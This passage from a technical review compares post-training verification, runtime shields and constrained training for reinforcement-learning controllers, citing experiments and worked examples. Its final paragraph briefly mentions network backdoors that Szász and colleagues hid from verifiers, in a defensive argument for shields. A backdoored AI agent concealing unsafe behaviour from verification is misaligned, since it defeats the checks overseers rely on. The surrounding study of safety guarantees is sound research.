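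Trainify avoids analysing the network by limiting what it can see:

1. Divide the state space into boxes.
2. Train the network with an ordinary algorithm, but give it the limits of the current box instead of the exact state.
3. For each box the agent can reach, compute the range of possible next states and draw an arrow to every box that this range overlaps.
4. Check the property on the resulting graph.
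5. If the check fails, halve the boxes where it fails and return to step 2.

The network takes the same action everywhere in a box, so the verifier queries it only once per box. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers of a MountainCar network from 16 to 200 neurons, verification time per round rose only from 27 to 29 seconds. For Verisig 2.0, which analyses the network itself, the time rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds on ordinary networks of the same sizes.

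The Trainify experiment covered 16 combinations of network and property on six control tasks. Trainify's agents passed all 16, while Verisig proved 8 for ordinary agents. Of the other eight cases, six involved properties that Verisig doesn't support, and simulation found real violations in the remaining two. The experiment therefore has no clear example of a safe agent that Verisig failed to prove safe. Average rewards were similar, with Trainify's higher in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two.

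Boxes can also cause false alarms. Suppose a cruise-control agent brakes when the gap is 20 to 20.5 metres and the closing speed is 4 to 4.5 metres per second. After 0.1 seconds, the gap is 19.55 to 20.1 metres and the closing speed is 3.9 to 4.4 metres per second. If every box spans 0.5 metres of gap and 0.5 metres per second of closing speed, this range overlaps a box with a smaller gap and the same closing speed. The graph then contains a path on which the gap shrinks by half a metre at every step and the car never slows down, so the check reports a crash even if the agent always brakes.

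Trainify responds to a counterexample by splitting the boxes and continuing training, without testing whether the counterexample is real. To limit the number of boxes, it splits only along variables that appear in the property. Closing speed doesn't appear in "the gap stays above zero", so no amount of splitting would remove this false alarm. The user would have to start with closing-speed boxes narrower than 0.1 metres per second.

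A successful proof covers the final network together with its box lookup, in a known environment without randomness. The proof is valid only if step 3 includes every possible next state. Trainify computes the ranges of next states with SciPy, a general numerical library, and a numerical optimiser can miss the true maximum. The paper's example gives a range of −0.0035 to 0.0165 for a car's next velocity, but the formula gives −0.0015 to 0.0189. This may be only a mistake in the text, but the same mistake in the software would invalidate a proof.

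Jin and colleagues used deep Q-learning and DDPG, a related algorithm for continuous actions, and had to change only the input layer and the form of the data. Other model-free algorithms should work too. But an agent already trained on exact states would have to be retrained.

### Turning a failed proof into a penalty

When a check fails, Trainify makes the boxes smaller but does not discourage the bad action. Reintrainer, introduced in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), also changes the reward.

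When a property fails, Reintrainer tries looser versions of it to find the strictest one that holds. Suppose the rule forbids accelerating at gaps below 5 metres, but the verifier can prove only that the agent never accelerates at gaps below 3 metres, a shortfall of 2 metres. In the next round of training, the penalty for a violation can depend on this shortfall and on how far the state is inside the forbidden region. Accelerating at a gap of 1 metre has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 at 4 metres. When there are several input variables, those that affect the network's output most count for more. If a property covers several steps, Reintrainer also adjusts the rewards of earlier steps.

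The method doesn't change the learning algorithm or the network, so it works with deep Q-learning, DDPG or PPO. The final proof covers the network itself, without a shield or a box lookup.

Yang and colleagues used Reintrainer to train seven networks on Trainify's six tasks, and all seven satisfied their properties. Only three did with ordinary training, and only three with Trainify. Trainify's four failures include two networks for a cart on a spring, for which Jin and colleagues had reported proofs of a similar property. The two studies may have used different horizons or limits. Reintrainer's average rewards equalled those from ordinary training in three cases and were higher in the rest, though the difference on the pendulum was within sampling error.

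Half of the six properties concern single decisions. In cart-pole, for example, the agent must push right when the cart is near the left edge and moving right and the pole is tilted far to the right. An agent can obey this rule and still let the pole fall. For properties over several steps, the verifier cannot handle randomness or an unknown environment.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the penalties leave the optimal policy unchanged. So if the most rewarding policy breaks the property, an agent that learns perfectly will break it too. In the corridor, where the reward favours speed, such penalties could not make going slow the best policy.

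Their verifier also exposed an error in an earlier proof, produced with the tool whiRL, about a network that controls internet congestion. whiRL's developers confirmed the error, which Yang and colleagues trace to a wrongly encoded property. Training against a verifier makes such errors more serious because the agent learns to satisfy the wrong rule.

### Training the agent to be easier to verify

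In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) make the verifier's calculation part of the training objective. They represent the environment as a small neural network and connect it to the policy network once for each time step. A bound-propagation tool then computes a box containing every state the agent could reach. It can also compute how a small change in each policy weight would move the sides of the box, so training can push the box away from unsafe states.

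For an obstacle between *a* and *b* and a reachable range from *l* to *u*, the penalty is

$$\max(u-a,\,0)\times\max(b-l,\,0).$$

If the obstacle lies between 10 and 12 metres and the range is 9 to 10.5 metres, they overlap by 0.5 metres and the penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Lowering the top of the range to 10.2 metres reduces the penalty to 0.6, and lowering it to 10 metres reduces the penalty to zero. Reducing the penalty can improve the proof even if the real agent never came near the obstacle, because a policy that is easier to bound gives a smaller box.

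The boxes widen with every step, so training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it. A change that makes step 30 safe could make step 10 unsafe, so the program keeps a list of regions that came close to failing earlier and continues to train on them. It also restarts the calculation from an intermediate box, which cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 to 25 seconds for a 20-step horizon in lane following.

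If the proof still fails for some starting states, the program groups them by the type of violation and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. The starting state then determines which controller runs. The table compares the results with the best of five constrained-training methods, chosen separately for each column.

| Task | Steps verified | Best constrained method | Controllers | Reward | Best constrained method |
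|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 1 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 2 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 4 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 2 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | More than 1 | 122 | 145 |

Each time step for the drones lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proofs over these horizons cover only one second in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly weaker than an invariant. They also sampled 10 million starting states per task and found no failure over full episodes of 500 steps. This supports an average failure probability of at most about 3 in 10 million, by the no-failure formula from the section on simulation.

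The proof covers the whole set of controllers and the rule for choosing among them, but only within the neural-network model of the environment. These networks have two layers of only 6 to 16 neurons each, and the proof includes no margin for differences between their predictions and the real motion. A model-free method can produce the initial agent, but later training uses the environment model at every update.

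### Running a shield only where the network may be unsafe

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained network unchanged. They trained more than 250 agents with PPO on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each task. In Particle World, where an agent moves around obstacles on a plane, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe decisions in all five agents.

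A full shield prevented every collision in a further test. However, it ran at every step, so an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it, even though it replaced only 5% to 11% of the agent's actions. To avoid most of this work, Corsi and colleagues find out in advance where the network doesn't need a shield:

1. Split the input space into regions and use sampling to label each one as probably safe or unsafe.
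2. Check every "safe" region with Marabou, an exact network verifier, and relabel it if Marabou finds a violation.
3. Merge the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
4. While the agent runs, switch on the shield only when the input lies in one of these merged regions.

Step 3 matters because an agent in Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and searching them all at every step would be slow. Merging can include some safe inputs in the unsafe regions, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. Compressing the regions into a logical formula was also tested, but checking the formula was slightly slower than using the list. The exact checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent.

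| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time with a full shield, relative to none | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time with the partial shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

The guarantee covers the network, the shield and the switch together. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact checks to save time, so those results, including the largest saving, rely on sampling. Sampling may label a region safe even if it contains a few unsafe inputs.

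The method works with agents trained with any model-free algorithm, if Marabou supports the network's activation functions. Writing the safety rules still requires knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### Switching to a fallback controller

In November 2026, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, presented a way to combine a trained policy with a slower controller that is certain to reach a goal and stay there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the trained policy's critic, an estimate of future reward that many algorithms learn alongside the policy. It starts with the critic's value for the first state as its record. At each step:

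1. Inside the goal region, the fallback controller acts.
2. Elsewhere, if the critic's value for the current state beats the record by at least ν, the trained policy acts and this value becomes the new record.
3. Otherwise, the trained policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time.
4. In all remaining cases, the fallback controller acts.

The proof shows that the trained policy eventually stops acting. If the critic's value starts at $v_0$ and can never exceed $\bar v$, step 2 can select the trained policy at most

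$$\frac{\bar v-v_0}{\nu}$$

times. The probabilities in step 3 have a finite sum, so they select it only finitely often. After that, the fallback controller is in charge for good and reaches the goal.

This can take far longer than an episode. For the pendulum, ν is 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is zero. If the critic starts at −100, the bound allows about 6,450 selections in step 2, but an episode has only 200 time steps.

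The next table shows the average rewards of well-trained policies and the share of 100 trials that ended in the goal region. The wrapper's "Guarded" setting relies mainly on the fallback controller.

| Task | Trained policy | Fallback | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

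The wrapper earned more reward than either of its parts on all three tasks. It does less well when the policy is poor or the setting gives the policy too much control. With a poorly trained pendulum policy given most of the control, only 12% of trials ended in the goal region.

CALF-Wrapper guarantees that the agent reaches the goal, but Malaniya and colleagues state that it doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations on the way. Their theorem also requires the fallback to be able to reach the goal from every state, so the trained policy must be unable to do anything irreversible. In the corridor, no controller can reach the exit after a crash, so the theorem doesn't apply.

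The theorem's assumptions rule out any probability of the fallback failing, although the theorem appears to allow a small one, ε. The assumptions require the fallback to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, but a failing run must eventually enter states from which success is unlikely.

The trained policy can come from any model-free algorithm that provides a value estimate. The experiments used PPO and TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. The wrapper needs no environment model, but someone has to prove that the fallback works, which usually requires one.

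### Making a verified part and an enforced part fit together

When a network controls some states and a shield controls the rest, both must keep the system inside the same safe set. Call this set *I*, and let it contain every starting state and no unsafe ones. Let *V* be the states in which the shield is off, σ(*s*) the network's action and *h*(*s*) the action that the shield allows or substitutes. With $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ again standing for the states that can follow action *a*, the combination is safe for unlimited time if

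$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Post}(s,\sigma(s))&\subseteq I &&\text{for every } s\in I\cap V,\\
\mathrm{Post}(s,h(s))&\subseteq I &&\text{for every } s\in I\setminus V.
\end{aligned}$$

The verifier proves the condition on the network, and the shield enforces the other condition. Every step that starts in *I* then also ends in *I*, however often control switches.

The verifier has to prove that the network always leaves enough room for the shield to brake. Proving only that the network never causes an immediate crash is not enough, because the car in the previous section that accelerated 12 metres behind another would pass that check, yet a shield that intervened a second later could no longer prevent the crash.

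If some risk is unavoidable, the verified network and the shield have to share a single limit. Suppose the network controls the corridor agent at A and the shield controls it at B, each with a crash risk of at most 0.03. The total risk can still reach 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0591. To keep the total within 0.03, the shield may use only the risk left over from A, which the developer can calculate as in Court and colleagues' method.

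The switch also needs a margin for sensor error. If the proof covers only gaps above 20 metres and the sensor can be off by 0.05 metres, the shield must be on whenever the measured gap is 20.05 metres or less. If the proof and the shield rely on the same environment model, one missing transition can invalidate both, so the shield is not an independent safeguard against modelling errors.

Retraining the network invalidates the proof for the states in *V*, but a shield computed from the environment model stays valid. The developer can therefore run the shield in every state until the verifier has checked the new network, although this takes extra computing time.

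## Comparing the two routes

The 2021 claim by Bacci and colleagues holds in one important case, when a verifier proves a policy safe for unlimited time. The policy is then as safe on its own as it would be behind an absolute shield computed from the same environment model, and that shield would never intervene.

### Why a proof can match a shield

Let *R* be the set of all states that the verified agent can reach under any disturbance the model allows. *R* contains no unsafe states, and from any state in *R* the policy's action leads only to other states in *R*. The backward search for an absolute shield starts from the unsafe states, $D_0$, and never adds a state from *R* to its growing set $D_i$, because the policy's own action always avoids that set:

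$$R\cap D_i=\emptyset\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Post}(s,\sigma(s))\cap D_i=\emptyset\ \text{ for every } s\in R\ \Rightarrow\ R\cap D_{i+1}=\emptyset.$$

The shield therefore allows the policy's action everywhere in *R*. For example, a shield that lets a car accelerate only at gaps above 17 metres has no effect on a network that accelerates only at gaps above 20 metres. This conclusion holds if the policy and the shield both receive the exact state and the shield blocks only the actions it must.

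Similarly, if a verifier shows that a policy fails with probability at most *p*, Court and colleagues' risk-budget shield would also allow that policy, given the same limit and exact bounds. The agent can set the budget for each next state to its probability of failing from that state, and the average of these budgets equals its current failure probability.

A proof about a trained agent is equivalent to an absolute shield from the same model only for that agent and a particular set of starting states. It is not stronger, because the shield protects any network, including later versions, starting from any state where safety is still possible. A proof can be stronger than the guarantee of a shield that looks only a few steps ahead or limits the risk of each decision separately. It is usually stronger than the guarantee from constrained training, because the known bounds on expected cost are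 so loose.

### Where the guarantees differ

| | Post-training verification | Shield | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The policy alone avoids unsafe states, or its failure probability has a proven bound | Agent and shield together avoid unsafe states, or stay within a risk limit | At best, average cost stays near a limit |
| For how long | Unlimited if the verifier finds an invariant, otherwise a fixed number of steps | Unlimited for absolute and risk-budget shields, often a fixed number of steps for others | The length of an episode, often with later costs discounted |
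| Against which disturbances | All those in the model | All those in the model | Those met in training, as often as they occurred there |
| Environment model | Needed by the time of the proof | Needed before the shield can protect anyone | Not needed |
| Exploration | Not covered | Covered, if the shield is on from the start | Mostly not covered, as agents often exceed the limit |
| If the method fails | There is no proof, and the developer must repair, replace or shield the agent | There may be no safe action, or so few that the agent achieves little | The agent exceeds its limit, perhaps unnoticed until someone measures it |

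The 2021 claim applies only when a proof succeeds, and with sensor noise, Bacci and colleagues found a proof for only 5 of 22 cruise-control agents. A shield can keep a system safe even if the agent's network would fail verification. But neither method can help from a starting state where no policy is safe.

Verification and shielding both work with any training method, so this is no reason to prefer verification. Bacci and colleagues count it among the advantages of their approach, but Bastani's shield likewise makes no assumptions about the learned policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tests shields around an agent that pursues reward and disregards safety, one trained to be timid, and one that acts at random.

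A verified agent needs no backup controller, which could itself fail, and nothing overrides its actions in the middle of a task. It also uses less computing time while it runs. If a proof takes two hours and a shield needs 10 milliseconds per step for a car that acts ten times a second, the shield will have used as much computing time as the proof after 720,000 steps, or 20 hours of driving. Often the total matters less than whether each check finishes before the next action is due.

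Preparing a shield can be easier than verifying a network. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states, whereas the largest Markov chain that COOL-MC checked had 1.8 million. This is partly because a shield's model can leave out more features.

### Bastani's comparison

Few experiments compare the two routes directly. Bastani set out to show the benefits of model predictive shielding over verification before deployment, but the experiment does not run a verifier on the learned policy. It compares three controllers for a cart that has to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright:

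- the learned policy alone
- the learned policy with the full shield, which can use a recovery policy for up to 100 steps
- the learned policy with a reduced shield that has no recovery policy, so the cart can never leave the invariant set.

Over 200 steps, the length of the training runs, the learned policy and both shields were completely safe. The learned policy earned the most reward, and the reduced shield earned the least because it could hardly move the cart. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, both shields remained completely safe, but the learned policy's safety probability fell almost to zero.

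Bastani defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe. By that definition, it could not be below 20% if the first 200 of 1,000 steps were safe, so the published figure may refer to whole runs instead. Either way, the result shows the risk of verifying only a short horizon, because a correct proof for 200 steps would not have revealed the later failures. Those failures would have made it impossible to prove safety for unlimited time.

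The experiment is weak evidence about model-free agents, because Bastani trained the networks with an algorithm that uses the equations of motion. The shield's invariant set also relies on an approximation of those equations. Bastani notes that the formal guarantee does not hold in this case, although the approximation is very accurate.

Bastani's argument about scale is more persuasive. A proof before deployment has to cover every situation the robot might meet, including every arrangement of obstacles. Twenty places that may or may not contain an obstacle allow about a million arrangements. Model predictive shielding checks only the arrangement in front of the robot, and the time per check grows linearly with the number of steps it simulates.

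### Verifying and shielding the same agents

Corsi and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they applied a verifier and a full shield to the same freely trained networks. They report that none of the hundreds of networks with near-perfect test results was safe for every input. In Particle World, the five selected networks had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and 0% with one.

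Computing the shield took 2.7 seconds, far less than verifying a network, but the full shield slowed the running agent considerably. The slowdown depends partly on the number of safety formulas, and Corsi and colleagues used 1,000, so not all shields slow an agent this much. The verifier checked only single decisions, so the experiment does not show how many of these agents would pass a check of the closed loop.

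### What shields cost in reward

A shield can lower an agent's reward or raise it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested three shield designs with five model-free algorithms and ten random seeds each. One replaces unsafe actions, one changes them as little as possible, and one removes them from the agent's choices. On the main task, keeping a simulated quadrotor stable, shielded agents never violated the safety limits, while unshielded agents still did after their training had converged.

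Of the three designs, replacing unsafe actions gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. When penalized for each intervention, agents using this design earned more than the average unshielded agent. The shielded agents learned about as fast as the unshielded ones, or faster. Both test systems are simple, with at most six state variables, and the method used to represent the safe states becomes too computationally demanding for much larger systems.

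A shield also helped in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where agents choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Without the shield, the average wait on cart-pole fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds, and the system strayed further from its target state.

The largest experiment on this question is less favourable to shields. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, some with a shield and some without, and tested them with the shield on and off. The next table shows results for PPO agents that had to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions while obeying a speed limit. Each row averages ten agents with 100 test runs each. The shield here switches to a backup controller when the spacecraft is about to leave a precomputed safe set.

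| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations per run, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| Free, with a penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Shielded | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Shielded, with a penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Shielded, learning from the corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The penalty removed about 99% of the violations whether or not the agent had trained behind a shield. Shielded training improved docking in this experiment, but across all the experiments Hamilton and colleagues found unshielded training with a penalty the most consistently effective. They recommend shielded training with a penalty if exploration itself has to be safe. But neither method produced safe policies. The agents still averaged about one violation per run, so at least some would fail verification.

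Hamilton and colleagues also warn about such comparisons in general. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some had given the safer method easier starting states or tuned only its settings. Some had also made the unsafe agents learn to recover from crashes, which no real vehicle could do. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the researchers corrected for such differences.

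### How often constrained agents pass verification

Constraining an agent's training can reduce the number of faults a verifier finds, but it rarely removes them all. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) compared 600 agents trained to steer an endoscope through simulated colons, 300 with ordinary PPO and 300 with a Lagrangian method. The verifier checked four rules about single decisions. All 300 ordinary agents broke the first rule, compared with 221 of the constrained ones. Three constrained agents passed all four checks.

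The difference on the first rule is far too large to be chance. But the constrained group's lead in complete passes, three to none, could be chance, because all three would fall in that group about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Two other studies found the same pattern. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), a surgical agent trained with safety rules had an average violation rate of 3%, compared with 27% for one trained without them. Agents trained on only some of the rules obeyed those perfectly but broke the others much more often. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) found fewer unsafe decisions in PPO agents trained with penalties based on the safety properties themselves.

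These studies count faults in single decisions, so they do not show how often constrained agents stay safe over a whole run. A fair test of the 2021 claim, which none of these experiments carries out, would train unconstrained, shielded and constrained agents on the same task, then verify the closed loop of each with the same model and horizon.

### An agent trained wholly in simulation

If crashes during training do no damage, protecting exploration has no safety value. The developer can train freely with a penalty for violations, as Hamilton and colleagues recommend, and then try to verify the trained agent. If the proof succeeds, the agent can run without a shield. Otherwise, the developer can still add a shield to the finished network, either everywhere or only in the regions where the proof failed.

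The main reason to plan for a shield from the beginning is that the task has too many possible situations to verify in advance, such as driving among unfamiliar obstacles. The developer should then also test the agent with the shield on, because frequent interventions can make the agent useless. Training behind the shield makes most sense if the shield will stay on after deployment.

Training in simulation makes it easy to use the simulator's equations for the proof, but any mistake in them will affect both the training and the proof.

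### A robot that learns in the real world

Post-training verification comes too late to prevent accidents during learning. Verifying every intermediate policy would require a new proof after each update. At two hours per proof, a training run with 100 rounds of updates, as in Hamilton and colleagues' PPO experiments, would need about 200 hours of verification. The untrained first policy would also be unlikely to pass.

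A shield is the better choice here if a sufficiently accurate model is available before training starts. The model can leave some facts unknown. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that become less restrictive as the agent gathers information, for example about whether another aircraft is cooperating. In the paper's experiments, no shielded agent reached an unsafe state, while unshielded agents did so during training and, in all but one environment, after it.

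If the robot also has to learn the model, its early exploration is only as safe as the first, least accurate version of that model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the benchmark is a shield computed from the true model, which is expected to outperform one computed from a learned model. Constrained training needs no model, but the robot will probably exceed its limit while learning, so this method is suitable only where the developer can tolerate those violations, such as a slow robot bumping into padded walls.

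Evidence from physical robots is still limited. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* identified 47 studies of methods with hard safety guarantees and found few real-world applications among them. It also calls for verifying the robot's perception system, which the shield relies on.

Once learning has finished, the developer can try to verify the final policy and, if that succeeds, remove the shield.

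### An agent bought from a supplier

The buyer cannot choose how this agent was trained, and a supplier's statement that it trained under a cost limit says little about the finished policy. The options depend on what the supplier hands over:

- With the network's weights and an environment model, the buyer can try to prove the closed loop safe.
- If the buyer can only query the agent, exact verification is still possible when the environment has few enough states and the agent has no hidden memory.
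- With a simulator but no model, the buyer can estimate the failure probability from test runs.
- If the buyer has an environment model and can intercept the agent's actions, a shield works without access to the network.

*CORE-RL* (2026) develops reliability certificates for agents whose internal workings are unknown. On a simulated car task, an agent trained with ordinary PPO failed certification even without added noise. Certification can help a buyer reject an agent, but a pass applies only to conditions like those in the test.

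The buyer should also ask whether the supplier trained the agent behind a shield and whether that shield is included. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, agents trained with a shield succeeded in 92% of runs with it and 34% without it. Test results from the complete system would therefore mislead a buyer who received only the network.

A shield is particularly useful if the buyer does not trust the supplier. Because it checks each action the agent chooses, it blocks unsafe actions even if the network contains a backdoor like those that Szász and colleagues hid from verifiers, as long as the supplier does not control the shield or its sensors. The buyer can also keep the same shield when the supplier sends an updated network, whereas a proof about the network has to be redone.
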